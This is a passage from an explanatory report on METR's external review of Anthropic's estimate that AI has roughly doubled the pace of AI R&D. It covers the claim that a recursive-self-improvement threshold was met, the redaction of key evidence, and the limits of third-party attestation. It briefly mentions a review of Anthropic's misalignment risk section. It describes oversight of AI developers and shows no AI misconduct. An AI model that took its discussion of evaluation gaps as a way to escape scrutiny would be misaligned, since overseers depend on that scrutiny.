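| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Most of the METR team shares the overall judgement, which covers well-specified tasks, where graders can check the answer. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. In an informal poll, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight, as it had the survey in the February report. An engineer may set up an experiment in an afternoon but then wait days for the training run.

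These figures describe October, so they don't show that the July models had crossed the threshold. The acceleration also has more than one cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is short of two if the threshold counts only AI's contribution. The uncertainty is much larger than that gap, however. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence less cautiously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that the threshold "has already been crossed".

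### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Anthropic had been moving publicly towards a similar position. On 2 November, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported the company's view that current models had not reached the threshold but future ones might soon. Anthropic wrote in its amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

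*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic bases its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was assessing one existing model in the system card and forecasting its future progress in the amendment.

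Anthropic announced the change five days after METR's review, but neither the dates nor the published statements establish that the review caused it. Anthropic had signalled the change before METR published, though it may already have known what to expect from the review, because METR had been working with the company since 12 August.

Anthropic did not concede the objection in the announcement either. METR had argued that the July models might already have crossed the threshold and that the August wording obscured this. Anthropic's later decision is compatible with the August wording having been right. The dispute matters less for future models, since the threshold now counts as met either way. The disagreement about the July models is unresolved and is recorded in METR's review.

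### Settling a doubt with evidence the public can't see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

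Earlier redactions had been much smaller. In 2025, METR found that Anthropic had marked all its cuts in the public report and that they reasonably balanced secrecy and openness. Only the redacted details comparing the models' abilities were material to METR's assessment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies including Anthropic, METR stated that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

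With a statement like that, readers can judge the argument by what is on the page, and a serious flaw there would undermine the conclusion. The November study doesn't give them this assurance. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which raises a legitimate doubt. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. An outsider can't tell whether the hidden evidence helps to choose between these explanations.

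Readers do have METR's word. In the terms used for the electric light, the measured claim is that METR examined the evidence and judged that progress had roughly doubled, which is plainly true. The useful claim is that progress has roughly doubled. How well the measured claim supports the useful one depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same judgement if progress had not roughly doubled. Newspaper articles about the finding add no support, however many there are, because they all rely on that judgement.

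There are some grounds for trusting the study. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic provided free use of its models but did not pay METR, which kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

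METR's terms with Anthropic differ between engagements, so a reader can't judge how independent a text is from METR's name alone. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, subject to METR's final approval. For a brief October review of the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic could veto publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

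An attestation is most useful for facts that any competent reader of the documents would report the same way, such as whether Anthropic marked its redactions, and is weaker for matters of interpretation. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence on acceleration had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Another evaluator with the same access might have settled on 1.5. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

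A reviewer may also be repeating the developer's own account. Anthropic's mistaken first answer about training pressure came in a private checklist, where no outsider could have challenged it. The mistake came to light because METR asked a follow-up question and Anthropic looked again. METR had wanted to verify the checklist by interviewing staff who had not seen the company's answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of training compute.

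A second evaluator with the same access would help, especially if it made its own estimate before seeing METR's. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which would show the evidence to people Anthropic did not choose. Anthropic could also publish the redacted material once it is too old to help competitors. Outsiders could then check METR's judgement, but too late to influence the decisions that relied on it.
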